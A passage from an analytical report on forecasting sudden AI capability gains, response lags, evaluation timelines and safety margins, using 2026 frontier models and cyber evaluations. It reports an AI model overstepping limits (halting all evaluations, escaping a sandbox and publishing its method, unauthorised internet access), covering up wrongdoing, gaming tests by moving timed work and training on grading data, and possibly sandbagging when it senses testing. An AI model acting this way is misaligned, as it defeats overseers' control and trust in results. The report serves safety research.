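The forecasts also depended on the random seed, with an average error on Delphi of 10.2 points when the researchers used one seed for each amount of compute and 3.3 points when they averaged over several. The method needs a worked solution to every problem, and its most accurate version also needs a stronger model that divides text into tokens in the same way. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test it on dangerous tasks or on agents, although they suggest that a hint for an agent could replay part of a successful attempt.

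### How much warning this gives

A developer needs these ranges in months. The conversion depends on how fast compute grows, so the table uses an illustrative rate in which compute for the largest models quadruples every year.

| Forecast | Range in compute | Time at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues: when an ability first appears, on four tests | 1.9 to 4.3 times | 6 to 13 months |
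| Patel and colleagues: scores on ten multiple-choice tests | 18 times | About 2 years |
| van Adrichem and colleagues: school mathematics, up to where the ability appears | About 100 times | About 3 years |
| The same study: score of the largest model | 1,000 times | About 5 years |

These times are probably overestimates, because models also improve through better algorithms. If algorithms and compute together had the effect of sixteen times more compute each year, every time in the table would halve. The researchers also made all the forecasts in the table for models that already existed.

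How much warning a forecast gives may depend more on when a developer trains its small models than on how far it can extrapolate from them. Suppose a developer settles on its data and design in March, trains its small models that month and trains the large one from April to June. It would have the forecast three months before the finished model, whether the small models used a tenth of the large model's compute or a thousandth. If the developer then began a safeguard that takes six months to build, it would be ready three months after the model. Small models built to last year's design could give an earlier but less reliable warning.

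## What the record of recent frontier models shows

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best test so far of whether frontier AI improves in jumps. It scored well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, and outside organisations measured its skill at attacking computers. Enough models have followed it to give some idea of whether the rise lasted.

The record contains all three kinds of sudden gain. Mythos Preview showed a jump in one skill, turning known software flaws into working attacks. General ability has probably followed a faster trend since late 2025, at least at Anthropic. Models can now complete a simulated attack on a company's network, whereas the best earlier model got only halfway on average. For some other gains, including a rise from under 1% to 70% on a reasoning test, there is too little data to tell a jump from a faster trend.

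### How one number combines many tests

No single test can follow AI for long, because models soon saturate it. A capability index gets round this by combining many tests. Anthropic adapted its index from one run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It gives each model an ability *A* and each test a difficulty *D* on the same scale. In the usual form of the theory, a model's expected score is

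score = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *D*)))

where *s* sets how sharply the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The table uses invented numbers, with *s* at 0.2.

| Test | Difficulty | Older model, ability 150 | Newer model, ability 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 130 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Medium | 150 | 50% | 88% |
| Hard | 165 | 5% | 27% |

A computer finds the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit the scores. Two models can be compared without being given the same tests if other models' scores link those tests, just as two chess players who have never met can have comparable ratings.

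The easy test barely separates the two models, so the index can place a very strong model accurately only if there are enough hard tests. Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests. Most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had wide error bars.

### The slope ratio

To look for a change of pace, Anthropic plotted its best models' index scores against time. It fitted one straight line to the scores up to a chosen model and another to the scores from that model onwards. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the turning point, and the later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one.

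If the turning point is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 points a year after it. If it is placed at Opus 4.6, the rate went from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The 67.4 figure rests almost entirely on the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later than it did, that rate would have been about half as high.

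The ratio stayed relatively stable when Anthropic removed groups of tests and models. Anthropic also refitted the index with only the data available at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. It was least sure about the choice of tests, since another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

A single high point steepens the late line whether it reflects a one-off jump or a faster trend, so the ratio can't distinguish the two, but scores from later models can. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it roughly five months ahead. If that was a one-off jump and the old pace then resumed, the best model a year later would still be about 6 points above the old line. If the pace had also doubled, it would be about 19 points above. Epoch AI makes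 this kind of comparison when it tests for acceleration, fitting a straight line, a line with one bend and several steadily steepening curves to the same data.

After a one-time jump in capability, a developer has to catch up only once and can then return to its old review schedule, but it needs a new schedule if capability keeps growing faster than before.

### What the next models did

The first evidence after Mythos Preview suggested a return to the old trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only about one point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. This was weak evidence, because Opus models are smaller than Mythos models and Anthropic's staff had been able to use Mythos Preview for only a few weeks.

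Better evidence came in November 2026 from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, after its staff had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

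METR's data included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that from the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well, but warned that the error bars are large enough for the pattern to be noise.

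Anthropic's models did not return to the old trend. Most likely the trend is now faster, perhaps with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview. Outsiders can't test this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Human research or AI

Whether the faster pace will last depends partly on what caused it. In April, Anthropic attributed it to research by humans. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and confirmed that they had worked without significant help from AI. These interviews were its most direct evidence, but also the hardest for outsiders to check, because it couldn't publish the details.

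Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, and the average answer was about four times. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so Anthropic estimated that this gain would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Staff had also reported several major research contributions by the model, but on closer inspection these proved smaller than first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

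By November the balance had changed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though METR thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, because Anthropic was explaining the work that led to Mythos Preview and METR was describing the company several months later.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much help would be needed to double the pace. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment. The calculation has three steps:

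1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If each normally supplies half the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double.
2. Better algorithms require researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute stays the same, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so a threefold gain takes nine times the labour.
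3. The easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, so the help has to keep growing just to maintain it.

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the required gain was four to nine times at the start and is about ten times now. Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about twelve times. By Anthropic's April estimate, even a twelvefold gain would not be enough to double progress, so either METR has overstated AI's share or Anthropic had overstated how much help doubling would take.

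If AI is now the main cause, better models could keep increasing the pace. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and now expect an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in 2027. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

### Longer software tasks

METR also publishes the best-known measure of progress on software work, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on as many of the tasks as it can and estimates the rest, gives the same tasks to the models, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Human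 working time is used here as a measure of difficulty, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in much less time.

| Period or date of estimate | Time for the software horizon to double |
|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (about 6.5 months) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (about 4.3 months) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days (about 2.9 months) |
| METR's update of November 2026 | About 3.6 months |

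The first three figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision that added 73 tasks and removed 15. The change in tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements again in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with new tasks that include much longer ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports the doubling time of 3.6 months and says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The best horizon in METR's January revision was about 5.3 hours, for Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. A 40-hour working week is just under three doublings from there.

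Software ability is therefore growing almost twice as fast as it did between 2019 and 2025, but not clearly faster than it has since 2024. The acceleration began well before Mythos Preview. A jump at Mythos Preview would have been hard to see, because METR could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had then. METR added a warning about this limit on 8 May, the same day it added an early version of the model to its chart. METR had no measurement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

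Equal doublings of a model's time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The underlying ability can therefore improve faster or slower while the doubling time stays the same.

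Models also perform worse on real work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from a capability index with those OpenAI and Google measured on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Models do worse, too, when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and its staff found none of the results useful.

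This should make developers cautious about equating a week-long horizon with a week of ordinary office work. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, which resemble METR's tasks more than most office work does because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a step has worked.

### Attacks on computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures time horizons for cyberattacks in the same way but requires an 80% success rate. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months.

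At the slower rate, the tasks that models can finish become 2.8 times as long in a year, and at the faster rate 5.9 times as long. A developer that planned by the November figure would underestimate task length by a factor of two after twelve months. The February estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, so the change is partly a correction to AISI's picture of the past and doesn't show that AI suddenly sped up over the winter. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single result was left out, so the faster trend doesn't depend on one unusual model.

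Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. A large part of the problem was that its tests included only six tasks that took human experts eight hours or more, and the longest took twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. The results therefore show that both models were above the trend, but not by how much.

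AISI also runs longer attacks on simulated company networks. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best earlier model, Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

This is the third kind of sudden gain, in which ability crosses a level where harm becomes possible. An average improvement of six steps was enough to turn an attack that no model had completed into one that sometimes worked. The number of steps completed was a warning sign, as the average bag weight was at the mill, but the number of completed attacks stayed at zero until Mythos Preview.

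AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that had tested only the earlier version of Mythos Preview would have missed an ability that appeared without any change in the model's name.

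These networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, and the models started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended systems, but AISI can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) offers a better estimate of the size of the gain, because it uses newer tests that the models had not yet saturated. It combines about fifteen cyber tests into an index and compares each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

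Mythos Preview's result counts as a jump, since even the low end of the interval puts it three months ahead of the trend. GPT-5.5 is harder to classify, because a one-month lead may be only the usual scatter around a trend. Epoch AI explains that people who concluded the two models were about equal were often looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

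The index mostly measures exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker must first find a flaw, and the evidence for a jump in models' ability to do that is much weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded by twenty-one organisations was 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they were searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

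The software library curl allows a cleaner comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. It is also among the most heavily checked software in the world. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this to mean that AI was already very good at finding flaws. But one well-maintained library can't represent all software, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model on par with elite security researchers.

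The jump in exploitation is just as dangerous despite the curl result. If models could already find flaws but rarely exploit them, they have improved at the step they were worst at.

It is not clear whether the jump in cyber skills was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, in June, and Epoch AI judged it only modestly better than Mythos Preview. When the security company Irregular tested the models on complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. The two months between the Mythos releases are too short to establish a trend.

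### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

The largest recent rise on a prominent test was on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

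Steady progress in ability can also produce near-zero scores followed by a steep climb, so a rise like this may not reflect a sudden jump. To tell the two apart, researchers would need scores from many models in between and a separate measure of each model's ability.

The software around the model also affects the score. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, a gain of nearly 30 points.

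### Jumps in older technologies

Past technologies give a rough idea of how often sudden jumps occur. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the research group AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. It found ten events that clearly produced jumps of more than 100 years on at least one measure, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. It listed another 53 that were smaller or less certain.

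Large jumps are therefore possible but unusual. The survey can't give a precise rate, because people looking for jumps are more likely to examine technologies in which they already suspect one. It is also better evidence about the chance that some technology will jump than about the chance that a given AI model will.

Mythos Preview's seven-month gain is small by that standard, but large for a field that moves this fast. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, it corresponds to cyber tasks about 2.8 times as long. A shipbuilder whose rival suddenly gains seven months can usually catch up before the next ship is finished, while an AI developer may need those months to build a safeguard.

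## How long checks take compared with how fast capability grows

Frontier models now change noticeably while people are still checking them. By AISI's faster estimate, the length of cyberattack tasks that models can finish doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about a fifth during a six-week delay and to almost six times its starting value during a year's delay.

Faster reviews leave much less time for capability to grow during a check, but they can't shrink a sudden jump, because the whole gain is already there when the first test starts. A developer can prepare for a jump only by leaving a safety margin, which means acting while models are still well below the dangerous level.

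### Where the time goes

The response lag has five stages, and a developer can lose time at each.

1. The capability exists. The clock usually starts during training, before anyone knows about the new ability, and it may run until the next scheduled review.
2. Somebody tests for it. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, although the roughly 1,000 test runs could in theory finish in about a day. Staff spend the rest of the time connecting the model, finding software that it works well with, restarting failed runs and looking for cheating.
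3. Somebody recognises it. While evaluating Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had let its models use only 200,000 tokens of text at a time when some could handle a million, and it had to repeat tests of an older model.
4. Somebody decides what to do. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement.
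5. A safeguard takes effect. A company can withhold a model at once, but it needs time to build and test a new filter. Part of this stage is also outside its control. Epoch AI expects that if skills like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, everyone who runs software would have to fix flaws much faster.

Developers can be slow to recognise a problem even after an incident. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes a test in which a system using OpenAI's models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not realise that its own test was responsible until five days after Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack.

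More frequent reviews shorten only the wait for the next review. If testing, recognition and a decision take a month in total and putting the safeguard in place takes another five, a capability that appears just after a yearly review may go 18 months without a safeguard. Reviewing quarterly, four times as often, only halves the longest wait, to nine months.

### Mythos Preview by date

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since wide internal use began |
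|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff begin wide use, after a 24-hour review | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes its analysis and limits access to selected partners | 42 |
| 8 May | METR adds an early version to its public chart | 73 |
| 26 May | Anthropic rewrites its threshold for novel biological weapons | 91 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases a successor, Mythos 5 | 105 |

The 42 days between internal use and publication are only a rough guide to the response lag. The capability existed before 24 February, since Anthropic had seen early signs of it in training. Staff must have recognised the leap some time before 7 April, because the company had already arranged for partners to use the model.

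The lag also depends on the kind of danger. Anthropic had a safeguard against outside criminals from the start, because the public had no access to the model. But the model could also do damage inside Anthropic from the first day it was widely used there.

Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped every similar evaluation other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message. It did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic says it was not aware of this level of risk when it first let staff use the model.

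### What a 24-hour review can find

Anthropic allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. For Mythos Preview, it added a day in which only a small group could use the model as an agent while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. The team replayed a week of real coding requests, tried to get the model to steal cryptographic keys, and repeated an automated audit while suppressing the model's awareness that it might be in a test. The team found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

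The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested the model hard enough in long working sessions, which are difficult to imitate with its automated auditor. Because only a small group had access, the model was also used for fewer kinds of task, and the short deadline led reviewers to focus on the most blatant failures.

Rare behaviour is hard to find in a day. Anthropic's monitoring found clear attempts by earlier versions to cover up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million sessions with its coding tool. If a model does something once in a million sessions, a sample of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of containing an example. For a 95% chance, a tester would need about three million sessions. Tests designed to provoke the behaviour can find it more easily, but only if somebody already suspects it.

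Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with a rehearsal on an earlier version of the model. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that testing before deployment is necessary but can't be the central means of control. That seems right for rare behaviour. Misbehaviour that occurs in one session in a hundred will probably show up within a day.

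The longer evaluation also had oversights, some of which Anthropic discovered late. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and warns that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. The company had also relied on experience with earlier models as evidence that the next would be safe, but it gave that argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which differed more from its predecessor than earlier models had from theirs. A jump in capability therefore weakens the evidence from past models when a developer has the least time to collect more.

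### How long outside evaluators get

Outside organisations usually have days or weeks to test a model before its release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. The table shows some of these figures.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
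| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, on biological risks | 8 days |

The figure for GPT-5 agrees with the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which puts OpenAI's longest period of continuous outside access at between two and three weeks. Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Many developers publish no figures, so the table may not be typical of the industry.

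Testers can have too little time to produce any result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take much longer. Another outside team tested whether Mythos Preview could rediscover five unpublished research insights. The model found four, and the testers blamed the missing fifth partly on a shortage of time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI got no early access to Mythos 5.1, although it had tested Mythos 5.

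A longer test adds to the response lag if staff are already using the model, but the drawback is small. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length grows by about 15% in the four weeks that the EU Code recommends, and a hurried test can easily be wrong by more than that.

### Gains that arrive after the test

A test measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to make a piece of code run faster, the model achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours, so changing the scaffold moved the same model from below the eight-hour mark to above the 40-hour mark. Mythos Preview, the newer model, achieved a 399-fold speed-up with the standard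 scaffold, less than Opus 4.6 achieved with the experimental one.

Giving a model more computing power when it is used has a similar effect. In its simulated attacks on company networks, AISI lets a model use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap in its time-horizon tests. AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving with a higher limit.

The developer may also keep training the model. A later version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, completed the "Cooling Tower" attack.

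A test score is a lower limit on what people may later get from the model. Four of 18 Anthropic staff surveyed thought that with three more months of work on its scaffold, Mythos Preview had an even chance of matching an entry-level researcher. If they are right, the developer might have to repeat its checks on the same model three months after the test.

### The arithmetic of delay

If a capability doubles in time *D*, it grows over a lag *L* by a factor of

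2^(*L*/*D*)

The table applies this to cyber tasks, using AISI's two estimates of the doubling time. The last column adds a jump of seven months of progress, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Mythos Preview, so the exponent becomes (*L* + 7)/4.7, with *L* in months.

| Lag | Growth if *D* is 8 months | Growth if *D* is 4.7 months | *D* of 4.7 months, plus the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.0 times | 1.0 times | 2.8 times |
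| 42 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 3.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 6.8 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 16 times |

Moving from a yearly review to a 42-day response eliminates most of the growth that happens before the developer responds, with or without the jump. But even a developer that responds within a day faces tasks 2.8 times as long as it planned for. A shorter cycle shortens people's exposure to the jump but doesn't make the jump smaller.

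Outside assessments can also be far apart. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents that four developers used internally. It found that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, in which an AI runs without the company's permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If the gap is eight months and the relevant skills grow as fast as cyber skills, agents will be able to finish tasks more than three times as long by the second assessment.

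Formal standards are slower still. Ziosi and colleagues give an interval of five years for ISO standards and three to twelve years for IEC standards. Over five years, the formula gives growth of about 180 times at the slower doubling time and 7,000 times at the faster one. These figures are not forecasts, since few trends last that long, but they show why a standard can't usefully contain a list of current tests. ISO/IEC 42001 mostly sets out procedure, which goes out of date more slowly, but its annex of risk sources may become outdated between revisions.

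### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but METR's evidence suggests that progress at Anthropic has sped up. It also treats growth as continuous, but users experience it in steps. In the 42 days after a release, a company may keep the same model or suddenly get a much better one. The formula gives an average over many such periods, so it is more useful for setting a policy than for predicting the next month.

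The size of the jump is uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, equivalent to a 1.6- to 6.8-fold increase in task length. Its estimate comes mainly from tests of exploiting known flaws, whereas AISI's doubling time covers a wider set of cyber tasks. Combining them assumes that both skills grow at the same pace.

Task length is also an imperfect measure of danger. Fithian found that equal proportional increases in task length are not equally hard for a model. A doubling from one hour to two may not affect a hospital's safety, while a rise from 11 hours to 13 would make the 12-hour break-in from the earlier example possible. The formula shows how out of date a check has become, but a developer needs a separate analysis of each hazard to know whether that matters.

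### How the check wears out

Even a fast check becomes less useful as models improve, because its results no longer distinguish one model from another. Anthropic used a set of AI research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, reasoning that a model that failed them could not greatly speed up research. Mythos Preview exceeded the best human performance on all of them, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that ability.

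A test can begin to saturate before models reach a perfect score. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the flaws in CyberGym, a test of more than 1,500 real software vulnerabilities, have descriptions too vague to identify them. A perfect model would score about 95%. Epoch AI suspects that the real ceiling is lower, so Mythos Preview's score of 83% may already be close to it.

When capability grows exponentially, making a test harder keeps it useful for only a little longer. If the longest task in a test takes a person 12 hours and models can manage three-hour tasks, models will reach the test's limit after two more doublings, or about nine months at AISI's faster rate. Extending the longest task to 24 hours adds only one more doubling, or 4.7 months. To learn how hard the new task is, evaluators also have to pay experts to spend a day or more on every attempt. Kinniment and colleagues say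 the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

As the tests lose value, developers rely more on judgement. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview could not yet replace its researchers mainly because staff had used it widely and it did not seem close. In the survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic suspected that such answers would change if it discussed them with the staff, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 and novel biological weapons "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Experienced staff may well be right, but outsiders can't easily check their judgement, and careful people may disagree.

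Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or appear more cooperative than it is. In about 29% of the sessions in its main behavioural audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs inside the model that it privately considered that it might be being tested.

Later models have been more aware of being tested. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that suspicion of a test influenced a concrete choice in 43% of audit sessions with Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. These figures use a stricter measure than the 29%, so the two don't form a single trend. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. This is a good objection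 because a model that suspects a test but acts as usual doesn't distort the result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Automated tests and tests during training

Automation can make known tests run faster, but running them is already a short part of METR's checks. If a two-week evaluation includes one day of test runs, making the runs ten times as fast saves less than a day. To save more, METR would have to automate setup, repairs and the search for cheating.

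People still have to supervise that search. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview cheated in two ways the company had not seen there before. When asked to speed up a program, it moved the work outside the part that the test timed. When asked to make forecasts, it found the grading data and trained its forecasting model on them. Staff checked every top score by hand. AI has also been little help in inventing new tests, since METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed ones useful. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

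Automated checking works much better where a computer can confirm the answer. Taylor points out that anyone can verify OpenAI's machine-checkable mathematical proofs in minutes. There is no comparable proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

A developer can save more time by testing earlier. Taylor compares most AI evaluation to testing a computer chip at the end of the production line, where the manufacturer learns only that the chip failed. Chipmakers also measure at each step, so they can find the fault while there is still time to act. If a six-week check begins eight weeks before training ends, the result will be ready two weeks before the finished model.

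Anthropic already tests several saved versions of a model during training and looks at the trend between them. For automated biology tests, it reports the highest score that any version achieved. Its trials with human participants took too long to run on the final version of Mythos Preview, so it ran them on an earlier version and used the automated tests to confirm that the two were about equally capable. This is a sensible way to save time, but it works only if the automated tests can still distinguish between versions. Early checks also miss problems. Anthropic screens its training tasks for flaws that might reward cheating, and it fixed many of these flaws before training Mythos Preview, but it still trained the model on some flawed tasks that the screening had missed.

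### Safety margins

A safety margin makes up for the delay that remains. The developer sets its threshold low enough that a model just below it can't become dangerous before the safeguard is ready. If *J* is the largest jump it wants to allow for, measured in months of ordinary progress, then

threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^((*L* + *J*)/*D*)

The table gives the threshold for the 12-hour hospital break-in, with a doubling time of 4.7 months.

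| Response lag | Threshold with no jump | Threshold allowing for a seven-month jump |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 9.8 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 6 months | 5.0 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 12 months | 2.0 hours | 44 minutes |

Speed and caution can partly substitute for each other. A developer that responds in 42 days can wait until models can do 3.5 hours of work, while one that needs a year has to act when they can do 44 minutes. Responding quickly is commercially valuable because it lets a company impose fewer restrictions on models that are still harmless.

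A developer with a six-month lag that allows for a seven-month jump will begin its safeguard 13 months before the trend reaches 12 hours. If no jump comes, it will finish seven months early. If the safeguard is a filter that blocks legitimate work, customers will complain throughout those seven months, and competitors with smaller safety margins will gain.

Anthropic set its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at roughly two years of progress compressed into one. It chose this level so that the threshold would be crossed early in a feedback loop, before progress became extremely fast. But the company can measure the pace only afterwards. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, so Anthropic could not use the rise in capability that led to it to judge how much the new model would contribute to its successors.

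In April, Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the early-warning threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that seven months later METR thought AI had probably driven much of the faster progress, though METR had no decisive evidence. If METR is right, Anthropic's models were close to the threshold before anyone had measured the change.

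To set a margin, the developer also has to know which threat the margin is for. It can work back from 12 hours to 3.5 only if someone has already thought of the hospital attack and estimated how long it takes.

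## Whether hazards are known in advance, and what companies do when they are not

Developers usually know the general kind of danger in advance, but not the form it will take. OpenAI had treated cyberattacks as a serious hazard since 2023, yet in July 2026 AI agents in one of its tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The plan-do-check-act cycle worked much better a few weeks later, with a hazard for which someone had written a test. A planned evaluation showed that a different model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's highest danger level for hacking, and the company restricted work on it within about a day.

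OpenAI paused some of its training twice that year and published enough dates for outsiders to follow each step. The pauses were costly and led to better safeguards, but the problem that prompted the first one, agents reaching the internet without permission, came back within weeks.

### How standards look for hazards

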